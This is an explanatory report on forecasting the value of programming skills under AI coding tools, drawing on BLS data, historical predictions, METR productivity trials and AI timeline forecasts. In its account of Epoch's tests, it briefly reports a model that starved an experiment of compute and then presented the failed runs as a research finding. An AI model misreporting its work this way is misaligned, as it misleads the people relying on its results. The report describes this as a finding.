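# Forecasting which programming skills will stay valuable as AI writes more code

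## What does it mean to forecast the value of a programming skill?

Programming skills are the abilities people use to build and maintain software, such as knowing a programming language or working out why a program fails. Employers have long paid well for them. In the United States, the median software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text and code, now write working programs from plain English descriptions. Students, hiring managers and teachers therefore have reason to ask which of these skills employers will still pay for in five or ten years. Forecasts contradict one another, partly because forecasters mean different things by "programming" and "valuable".

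### Tasks, skills and occupations

A task is a piece of work, such as fixing a bug. A skill is an ability that a person uses in tasks. For example, debugging is the skill of tracing a fault to its cause, and it helps in fixing bugs, testing, and reading other people's code. An occupation is a set of tasks that statisticians count as one job.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts computer programmers and software developers separately, though people often treat them as the same occupation. According to its *Computer Programmers*, a programmer turns a developer's design into instructions that a computer can follow, then tests and corrects them. A software developer works out what users need and designs the software. Developers must know programming well, but the bureau describes writing code as "not their primary responsibility". There were about 1.7 million developers in 2025 and 121,200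 programmers in 2024, and the median developer earned 35 percent more. Some developers write all their own code and some programmers do design work, and with experience a programmer may become a developer. O*NET's *Computer Programmers*, an official US list of the occupation's tasks, also includes tasks other than coding, such as writing user manuals, reviewing colleagues' work and training subordinates.

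Suppose a clinic wants its booking system to text patients the day before an appointment. A developer first has to understand the request, including whether a patient who booked an hour ago needs a reminder. The developer then designs the feature, deciding where to store each patient's consent and which outside service will send the messages. Next, the developer writes the code, tests it, and submits it as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the team's shared code. In code review, a colleague checks the change before the team accepts it. A week later the receptionists report that patients who rebook get two messages, so the developer fixes that and talks to them about what else has gone wrong.

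A tool that writes the code for this in a minute has taken over one task, and the clinic still needs someone for the others. How much of the job the tool has taken over depends on how much of the week went into writing code, and studies disagree about that. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 about their working week. Meetings and communication took about 12 percent of it, coding 11, debugging 9, design 6 and code review 5, with the rest spread over eleven other activities. These figures are rough, because only 8 percent of the developers invited replied and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), 21 developers at the software company SAP logged their tasks as they did them. Writing code made up 29 percent,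 ahead of meetings (17), debugging (14) and running tests (10). *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares several such studies, including one in which coding fills more than 60 percent of the week because it counts debugging and refactoring (tidying working code without changing what it does) as coding.

How much a tool could help depends heavily on the figure chosen for time spent writing code. If writing code takes a share *s* of the week and a tool cuts that time to zero without changing anything else, a developer can do at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as much work. That is 1.12 times as much at 11 percent, 1.41 times at 29 percent, and 2.5 times at 60 percent. The real gain could be above this bound, because tools now also help with debugging and testing, or below it, because more code means more code to check. In the survey in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), the 100 respondents typically spent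 about three hours a week on review, and 47 percent expected to spend more within five years, while 23 percent expected to spend less.

Even a large gain in productivity per developer need not reduce the number of developers, because people buy more software when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If a tool cuts both the labour in a program and its price by 10 percent, an elasticity of 2 means customers order 20 percent more software and developers have 8 percent more work (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). With an elasticity of 0.5, orders rise by 5 percent and the work falls by 5.5 percent.

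### What "valuable" can mean

People who call a skill valuable may mean that many jobs use it, that it pays well, or that it gets a beginner a first job. These measures can move in different directions. In a hypothetical firm, six experienced developers earn $140,000 each and four beginners earn $80,000 each, so average pay is $116,000. New tools take over the routine work, the four beginners leave, and the firm does not replace them. The firm now has 40 percent fewer developers, and average pay has risen 21 percent to $140,000 although nobody got a raise. A student who looked only at average pay would think the trade was a good one to enter, even though the firm no longer hires beginners.

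US programmers are a real but less dramatic example. Their median pay was $71,380 in 2010, according to an archived edition of the bureau's *Computer Programmers*, and $100,390 in 2025. That 41 percent rise was slightly less than the rise in consumer prices, so a typical programmer could buy about as much in 2025 as in 2010, even though the occupation had lost a great many of its jobs. A shrinking occupation also keeps recruiting. The bureau's projection for programmers (a projection states what employment would be in a target year if certain assumptions held) shows a loss of 7,200 jobs in the decade to 2034, but still about 5,500 openings every year as people retire or move to other work.

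None of these measures applies to a single skill. Employers pay for a person with many skills, so how much one skill adds to pay has to be estimated by comparison, for instance between job advertisements that ask for it and otherwise similar ones that do not. This method misses skills that employers take for granted, such as reading code, which few advertisements ask for even though nobody can review a pull request without it.

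### What the coding tools can do in late 2026

GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggested the next line or block of code in the editor as a developer typed. ChatGPT followed in late 2022, and developers began to paste in a bug or describe a function to get an answer. Both are coding assistants, which suggest code for a person to accept, edit or ignore. Early versions needed editing, as shown by tests that Yetistiren and colleagues ran and Brandebusemeyer and colleagues recount. Copilot got 28.7 percent of 164 short Python exercises fully right, and ChatGPT got 65.2 percent in a later round.

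A coding agent carries out a whole task. It reads the existing files, writes a change, runs the program, and uses the error messages to correct its code, repeating these steps until the tests pass or it gives up. Developers can choose automation use, where they hand over the task and accept the result, or complementary use, where they work on the task with the AI, questioning and steering it. Researchers often count both when they score an occupation's AI exposure, which is how much of its work AI could do or speed up, or is already used for. This is one reason a high score does not by itself mean that jobs will disappear.

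AI agents can now do some tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of its own laboratory, describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the lab still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The best-known outside measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times paid professionals on a set of software tasks, gives agents the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the human time, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, though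 the agent usually finishes several times faster.

METR warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

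A more basic problem is that METR's tasks are better defined than most jobs. Each comes with complete instructions and an automatic check of the result, and the people METR times are new to the project. Economists distinguish codified knowledge, which someone can write down and teach from texts, from tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to write down. The rules of Python are codified, but an established developer also relies all day on knowledge that is mostly tacit, such as the fact that the clinic's system keeps two lists of patients and the older one is wrong on Mondays.

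Results from ordinary work are weaker. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI disclosed in November that agents finished 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's internal data with extrapolations from METR's chart. For the best models in September, the extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about twelve minutes. Naam's comparison requires 80 percent success, which is stricter than 50 percent, and developers may well give agents problems that nobody could solve as stated, but the gap is probably too large for these factors to explain all of it.

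Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output by the standards they apply to employees, and in October the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgment. One model gave an experiment too little compute, so 22 percent of its runs returned no answer, and then reported the failures as a discovery about the AI systems under test. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because a model now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and it has partly automated that step in its daily work. A month later, Hong (2026) tested the newest models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard.

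METR's revised tests support the same conclusion. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results from a broader set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially at coding, but when they had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. So an agent in late 2026 will often finish a day's programming if someone has stated the problem exactly and a computer can check the answer. People still have to state the problem and check what the computer cannot.

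### Why firms hire junior developers

A junior developer is someone in roughly the first three years of paid software work, though some studies use an age band such as 22 to 25. Juniors traditionally fix small bugs, write tests, and make minor changes that a senior colleague has already specified. Of all developers' work, theirs is the most similar to what agents do best. It looks a lot like METR's test tasks, and METR compares the professionals it times to new hires who lack context.

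Firms have two reasons to hire junior programmers. Juniors do routine work for less than a senior would cost, and in a few years some of them become seniors who know the firm's systems, which is tacit knowledge the firm cannot easily buy. In a made-up example, a junior costs $90,000 a year, does routine work that would otherwise cost the firm $80,000, and takes up $20,000 of senior colleagues' time. The firm loses $30,000 a year, or $90,000 over three years, and may accept that as the price of a trained senior. If an agent can do the same routine work for $10,000, the loss rises to $100,000 a year, or $300,000 over three years, for the same trained senior. The calculation changes again if a junior with an agent can do work that juniors could not do before, and much of the argument about entry-level hiring is over whether they can.

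Training is easy to neglect because it takes so little visible time. Mentoring and onboarding were among the smallest items in the Microsoft developers' week, and Kumar and colleagues found that the developers wanted to do more of both.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast names a quantity and a date, and gives a probability or a range. "Coding will be worthless in five years" is hard to test because it's unclear what would count against it. A forecast also needs a comparison with a naive model, such as the rule that every occupation keeps its present share of jobs, because a forecast that does no better than the rule adds no information.

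Putting numbers in a forecast makes it easier to see early that it is wrong, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the naive forecast, which extended the trend since 2019, was somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, a new model measured about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

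The case also shows that a forecaster needs a quantity that somebody will still be able to measure when the forecast date arrives. The new model's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR had posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours, a level that Cotra expected the record to pass.

Official wage statistics are safer in that respect. Programmers' median pay grew by about 2.3 percent a year between 2010 and 2025, and at that rate it will reach roughly $112,500 in May 2030. Someone who expects coding agents to push that pay down should name a lower figure with a range around it. One accurate forecast would not prove much, since it could be luck. Over many forecasts, though, ranges that leave a one-in-five chance on each side should contain the outcome about three times in five, and the central figures should miss by less than the simple trend does.

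## How have well-known predictions about the end of programming turned out?

People have predicted the end of programming since about 1960, but few of their predictions gave a quantity and a date. Most contain a claim about tools (computers will write their own programs) and a claim about jobs (firms will need no programmers). A tool may do everything its inventor promised while the number of programmers doubles, so it makes sense to check the two claims separately, the first against what the tools could do and the second against what happened to employment.

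### From COBOL to "the last program"

A committee designed COBOL, a programming language for business, in 1959 and 1960. Its instructions use English words, as in "MOVE amount TO total". Gorelik (2026) recounts in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* that the committee "agreed unanimously that more people should be able to program" and wanted a language "suitable for inexperienced programmers", even if that made it somewhat less powerful. This partly came true, as many people who would never have called themselves programmers ended up writing some code. The larger hope was that managers would write their own programs and stop depending on specialists, but that did not happen. Although COBOL replaced symbols with English words, its users still had to give the computer every step exactly.

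Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who won both the Turing Award and a Nobel prize, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do "any work that a man can do", according to Gorelik. That would have included programming, and machines were nowhere near it by 1985. In a 1957 lecture quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Simon and the AI researcher Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

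Simon's best-known remark about programming also dates from the 1960s, according to a 2025 post by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, which the software developer Willison reproduced on a blog. Simon thought it "far more likely that the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become "all-powerful", and added, "More and more, computers will program themselves." Simon was comparing two extremes and set no deadline, so strictly speaking the prediction can't yet be proved wrong. Computers do now write a good deal of code, as Simon expected. But anyone who took the remark as career advice in the 1960s would have missed several decades of rising demand for programmers.

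The title of James Martin's book *Application Development Without Programmers* sounds like the same forecast. Gorelik dates the book to 1981, while Willison (2025), in *Application development without programmers*, gives 1982 and quotes the preface. Martin was promoting fourth-generation languages, in which the user describes the wanted result, such as a sales report by region, and the software works out the steps. The preface makes a narrower forecast than the title, and it came true. Martin wrote that computers had become cheaper than people, and that the number of programmers per computer was falling so fast that most computers "will have to work at least in part without programmers". Programmers per computer did fall, even though the total number of programmers rose, because the number of computers grew faster.

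Other predictions in the 1980s came from people with products or programmes to promote. In 1981 a British company launched The Last One, which turned menu choices into a BASIC program. Its creator called it "the last human-produced program that needs to be written", but people still had to write programs after it. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a project to build machines that would reason in logic and converse in something close to everyday language. It budgeted about ¥57 billion over ten years, but ordinary computers overtook the special machines before the decade ended.

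Gorelik kept a 1987 cutting from the Israeli daily *Maariv* with the headline "programming, a profession with no future". In it, a specialist named Ezra Ben-Kochav said that new tools halved a project's development time and that American students were turning away from computer science as demand for programmers shrank. In October 2004, Goff compared programmers with blacksmiths in *The Extinction of the Programming Species* and predicted that programmers would become "just as extinct in relatively short order".

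### What happened to the number of programmers

The counts for these decades are rough. *Software as Labor Process*, a history of programming work by Ensmenger and Aspray, cites an estimate of 2,000 to 4,000 US computing jobs in 1951. A widely quoted study put the number of programmers at 100,000 in 1967, with an immediate need for at least 50,000 more. The shortage led service bureaus in New York to give programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison. By Gorelik's figures, the United States had about 700,000 full-time computer programmers and as many software developers in 2000. If both groups count as programmers in the 1967 sense, the number grew about fourteenfold in 33 years, or roughly 8 percent a year.

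The counts may not be comparable over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began to count programmers only in 1972 and changed its categories in 1983 and 2000, according to *How many programmers are there?*, a page on the computing history site The Computer Boys. By 2000 the bureau had split computing work into about a dozen occupations, and some people once counted as programmers were classified as something else. Still, no plausible correction would turn fourteenfold growth into a decline.

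Between 2000 and 2019, the number of programmers fell 39 percent to 425,000 while the number of developers rose to 1.71 million, so the two occupations together grew by about half. Gorelik reads this as the narrow job of coding to somebody else's design giving way to the broader job of deciding what to build. That is probably broadly right, but some of the change must come from jobs being relabelled. The bureau's count of 121,200 programmers in 2024 comes from a different series, so comparing it with the 425,000 doesn't show that most of the remaining jobs vanished in five years.

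The forecasters of 1960 to 2004 were too optimistic about machines that think and roughly right about tools that save labour. They were wrong about total employment, but eventually right about employment in the narrow occupation of programmer.

Employers in the 1950s generally believed that programmers needed mathematics, because the first programs were scientific calculations. Then businesses bought computers for accounts and payroll. Ensmenger and Aspray report on a review of 1950s research into programmer selection, which found that a mathematics degree was not significantly related to job performance. The traits that did help were thinking logically, working under pressure, getting along with people and attending to detail, all of which help in any office job. IBM introduced an aptitude test for programmers in 1955, and many firms used it for years, although the research behind such tests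 remained inconclusive. Nobody in 1955 had much success predicting which specific abilities would make a good programmer, even though they were looking only a few years ahead.

### Huang, Amodei and Ng

In February 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the World Government Summit in Dubai that the usual advice to young people was out of date. He said that for ten or fifteen years almost everyone on such a stage had called it "vital that your children learn computer science". The HR Observer's *Jensen Huang on AI* then quotes him as saying "It's exactly the opposite", while NVIDIA's own account has "almost exactly the opposite". Huang added, "It is our job to create computing technologies that nobody has to program", with the result that "everybody in the world is now a programmer".

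Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and it was selling them at the event. In its account of the speech, it also announced that an arm of Dubai's electricity and water authority will build a data centre with Nvidia. A month later a reporter asked whether Huang still held the view, and TechSpot quotes his milder answer, that programming is "not going to be essential for you to be a successful person". In a May 2025 conversation transcribed by the Milken Institute (2025), Huang warned listeners that "you're going to lose your job to somebody who uses AI". This is a different claim, since it implies that the skill of working with AI tools becomes more valuable.

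Huang's prediction about tools has held up better than the hopes for COBOL. In late 2026, someone who cannot program can describe a small application in plain English and often get one that works. His prediction about careers included no date or number, and it can't be judged until the 2030s, when a child who was ten in 2024 will look for a first job.

In a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He expected it to be writing essentially all code within twelve months, or by March 2026 (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). He said people would still decide what to build and how the parts should fit together, though AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

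Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code was most likely to come true early at Anthropic, which sells coding tools and uses them heavily. The forecast was late even there. In June 2026, *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's production code. Nobody has a good count for the rest of the world. METR noted in February 2026 that Anthropic's coding agent wrote about 4 percent of the changes on GitHub, but that figure leaves out other companies' tools and AI-written code that people pasted in. Amodei had not said whose code he meant, so defenders and critics of the forecast can each find a figure that supports their view. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said AI had on the whole progressed as he expected, give or take a year or two, but he was unsure whether he had foreseen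 "the specific direction of code".

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much work is left for people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged in 2021–2025. If AI writes 80 percent of that code, people write the other 20 percent, which is 1.6 times the old average. At face value, each engineer is writing more code by hand than before. That is hard to believe, and the two figures probably don't count the same things. But the arithmetic shows that if total output grows enough, AI can write most of the code without the amount of human work falling in proportion, or at all.

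In early 2023 Anthropic advertised for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at up to $335,000 a year, and many news stories predicted that prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests to a language model, would become a profession. Hardly anyone said how many such jobs there would be or when. Two years later the *Wall Street Journal* called the job obsolete. Newer models understood loosely worded requests better, and people in ordinary jobs learned to write their own. The skill became so common that it stopped being an occupation, much as typing did, and a student who had trained only in prompt engineering would have chosen poorly.

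Ng argued against Huang's view in the March 2025 post that Willison reproduces. Ng wrote that discouraging people from learning to program would look like "some of the worst career advice ever given", because "as coding becomes easier, more people should code, not fewer". Ng's example was the move from punched cards to keyboards in the 1960s, which made programming easier and more worth learning. Ng too has an interest, as the founder of companies that sell online courses, many of them in programming and AI. The advice is also about who should learn to code, not who will be paid to do it. If everyone learns to code a little because it is easy and useful in every job, Ng is right even if firms hire fewer programmers. Students seem unconvinced for now, since Gorelik says that fewer of them want to learn to program each year.

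### An experiment that tested the forecasts

People can test right away whether AI makes programmers faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did so for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, and they collected forecasts of the result beforehand.

METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. The developers had worked on their project for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work their project needed, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. It paid developers $150 an hour, and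 they usually recorded their screens. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The design was strong because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, and AI can raise both even when no more work gets done, because it writes wordier code and makes it easy to split one change into three. Becker and colleagues instead measured how long each task took, including the changes that reviewers asked for.

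| Forecast or result | Change in time when AI is allowed | What a one-hour task becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| The developers, before starting | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| The developers, after finishing | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

METR gave the experts details of the projects and of the developers' experience with AI, and offered them up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. The developers' mistake is more interesting, because they had just done the work and still believed that AI had saved them time, when it had slowed them down. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could generally tell long tasks from short ones. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which developers report how much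 faster AI makes them.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it did not help. They knew their projects extremely well, so AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. It also lacked the tacit knowledge that established contributors have. The study had so few participants that its analysis of causes is only suggestive.

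The trial had only sixteen participants, and its confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent more time, so the slowdown may have been too small to matter. Becker and colleagues also warned that people working on small new projects, or in unfamiliar code, might well gain a lot. Most junior developers are in that second group, and trials that included juniors have given different results. The trial does establish that nearly everyone misjudged the effect of a widely used tool by some 40 to 60 percentage points, on two-hour tasks only a few months ahead. Anyone forecasting whole careers ten years ahead should expect to do no better.

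### What METR has found since

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covered more than 800 tasks, and paid $50 an hour, less than in the first experiment. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task time by 18 percent for the original developers, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

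METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. More and more developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent admitted holding back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The experiment was therefore missing the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

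Other methods give larger gains but have their own problems. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) analyzed 5,305 records of sessions in which seven METR staff members worked with a coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher treats that as a loose upper limit, and METR's second experiment helps explain why. Some developers in that experiment said they now chose different tasks to suit what agents are good at. If a developer uses an agent to finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, but would not have done the task without it, the agent has saved them little time.

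Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate how Anthropic's eightfold rise in code affects how much work its researchers get done. In the simplest economic model, output equals code raised to the power *b*, times all other work raised to the power 1 − *b*, where *b* is the share of time spent coding before AI. If researchers spent half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half, an eightfold rise in code multiplies output by the square root of 8, about 2.8.

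This exceeds the limit of 2 that would apply if AI only removed half of a fixed week's work, because Kwa's model assumes researchers also gain from code they would never have written by hand. That assumption is the weak point. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable work. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines for the same work, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold and the gain is close to 2. Kwa mentions other things that inflate the count, such as tools that METR staff now build because it is easy. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 but says others at METR disagree.

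In November METR tried a design that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models with each other, so it doesn't show how fast a person would be without AI. It does suggest that findings about AI tools go out of date within months, and the tools tested in the 2025 trial are now old.

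### Two forecasts that are still open

The AI Futures Project, a small group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The milestone measures how much the company values its AI tools, so a company could reach it and still keep every engineer, since it never has to choose between them and the AI. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved the median date of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the dates.

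The forecasts then moved sharply earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. This means a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50 percent chance before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks and so be able to do all white-collar work.

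The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

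The group grades its own predictions, which few forecasters in this field do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that the measurable quantities in their scenario had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July they thought the pace was nearer 75 percent, at which a year of predicted progress takes sixteen months. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that the group's predicted dates for AGI moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The group has no product to sell, but it argues for a pause in AI development, and near dates make that case more urgent.

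*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected between 20 April and 11 May from its standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. One question was about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it comes, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. Combining the experts' figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

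The panel's milestone is in most respects easier to reach than the one that Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance of being reached before 2028, so the disagreement is larger than the dates suggest. Part of the disagreement is due to timing, because the panel answered half a year earlier, before METR's report on Anthropic. The panel's shorter-term forecasts have also been too low. Its median expert predicted that the longest software task any AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Cotra made the same mistake in January when forecasting task length at 50 percent reliability. For eight-hour tasks at 80 percent reliability, which is much closer to what an employer would want, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public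 2037.

### "Programmers have always survived"

Many people answer all such forecasts by pointing to earlier ones that failed. Gorelik lists examples from COBOL to the 1987 headline and advises asking for better odds the next time somebody says that this time is different. The list is accurate, but Gorelik compiled it knowing how each prediction had turned out. It omits predictions that were too cautious, such as that a computer would never write useful programs from plain English. It also covers only one occupation, which still exists, whereas blacksmiths could have made a similar and much longer list until quite late in the history of their trade.

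Even at face value, the record is short. Suppose there have been five waves of tools since 1959 and programmers came through all of them. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after *n* out of *n* as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 6/7. That leaves one chance in seven that the next wave breaks the pattern. The rule also assumes that the next wave resembles the earlier ones, which is what people disagree about.

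The best reason to think the failure of earlier predictions does not carry over to AI is that every earlier tool needed exact instructions from a person. Someone using COBOL or a fourth-generation language had to know precisely what the program should do and say so in a form the machine accepted, whereas an agent will take a vague request and fill in the gaps. Gorelik replies that deciding what a program should do was always the real work, and that AI only takes away another chore, typing it out. The tests of late 2026 mostly support Gorelik for now, since agents still do much worse on work that needs judgment. But models are improving quickly, and if agents learn to ask the clinic's receptionists the right questions about text reminders, the ability to decide what a program should do will protect far fewer people.

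Counts of programmers show that demand for them grew each time programming became cheaper, so this isn't just a story told by survivors. It is less clear that better tools caused the growth. Computers were also becoming much cheaper over the same decades, as Martin noticed, and people found new uses for them. In his lecture *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra recalled the early "naive expectation" that more powerful machines would make programming easy, but people gave the bigger machines bigger problems.

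Employers were badly short of programmers in the 1960s. Ensmenger and Aspray argue that high-level languages and other innovations of the period reflect employers' worries about the supply of programmers and how to train and manage them. During a shortage, a labour-saving tool lets firms do work that had been waiting. It may have a different effect when firms already have all the people they want.

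Forecasts about tools have been wrong in both directions. Among recent ones, Cotra and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated in 2026 how well AI would do in tests. The experts in METR's trial greatly overestimated how much AI would help people in their ordinary work. News that AI has passed another test is therefore likely to reflect real progress, sooner than most forecasters expected, but people who hear it are likely to overestimate how soon it will change everyday work. Most wrong forecasts about jobs so far have predicted a decline that did not come, but all the completed cases date from before language models.

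Growth in the trade as a whole also hides losses within it. Between 2000 and 2019, the total number of programmers and developers rose by about half, but the occupation of turning other people's designs into code lost two in five of its jobs. Someone who trained only for that work in 2000 had to learn design, move to another kind of work, or compete for the remaining jobs.

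## How accurate have official job projections been for programmers?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected growth in the number of computer programmers for 2000 to 2010 and again for 2010 to 2020, but the number fell sharply both times. The BLS record is probably the best available test of how well anyone can forecast programming jobs. The agency publishes numerical projections for about 800 occupations ten years ahead and doesn't sell tools or courses, while most of the famous predictions about programming gave no number or date to check.

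### How BLS makes a projection

*Employment Projections*, a chapter of the BLS methods handbook, describes six steps for projecting employment, starting with the whole economy and ending with single occupations. BLS first projects the labour force. It takes the Census Bureau's population projections by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and multiplies each group by the share likely to be working or looking for work, which it estimates by extending past trends. The size of the labour force is the main limit on how much the economy can grow. BLS then enters it into a commercial model of the US economy, along with assumptions about productivity, inflation, energy prices and government policy, to project total output in the target year.

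Next, BLS splits that output into what households, investing firms, governments and foreign customers will buy, and works out how much each industry must produce to supply them, including what industries sell to one another. Suppose hospitals buy $100 of software. Software firms spend 10 cents on web hosting for every dollar they sell, and hosting firms spend 20 cents on software for every dollar they sell. The software industry must then produce 100/(1 − 0.1 × 0.2), or about $102, because the hosting firms need software too. BLS does this calculation for about 300 industries at once, using the formula *g* = *D*(*I* − *BD*)⁻¹*e*, where *e* lists final purchases, *B* records what each industry buys per dollar of its output, *D* records which industries make each product, *I* is the identity matrix (the matrix version of the number 1), and *g* is the output of each industry.

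To turn output into jobs, BLS fits an equation to each industry's past data. The equation relates hours worked to output, to wages relative to prices, and to a time trend that represents technical change. If firms in an industry have needed slightly less labour per dollar of output every year, the trend continues that decline, so the projections include ordinary, gradual automation even without considering AI.

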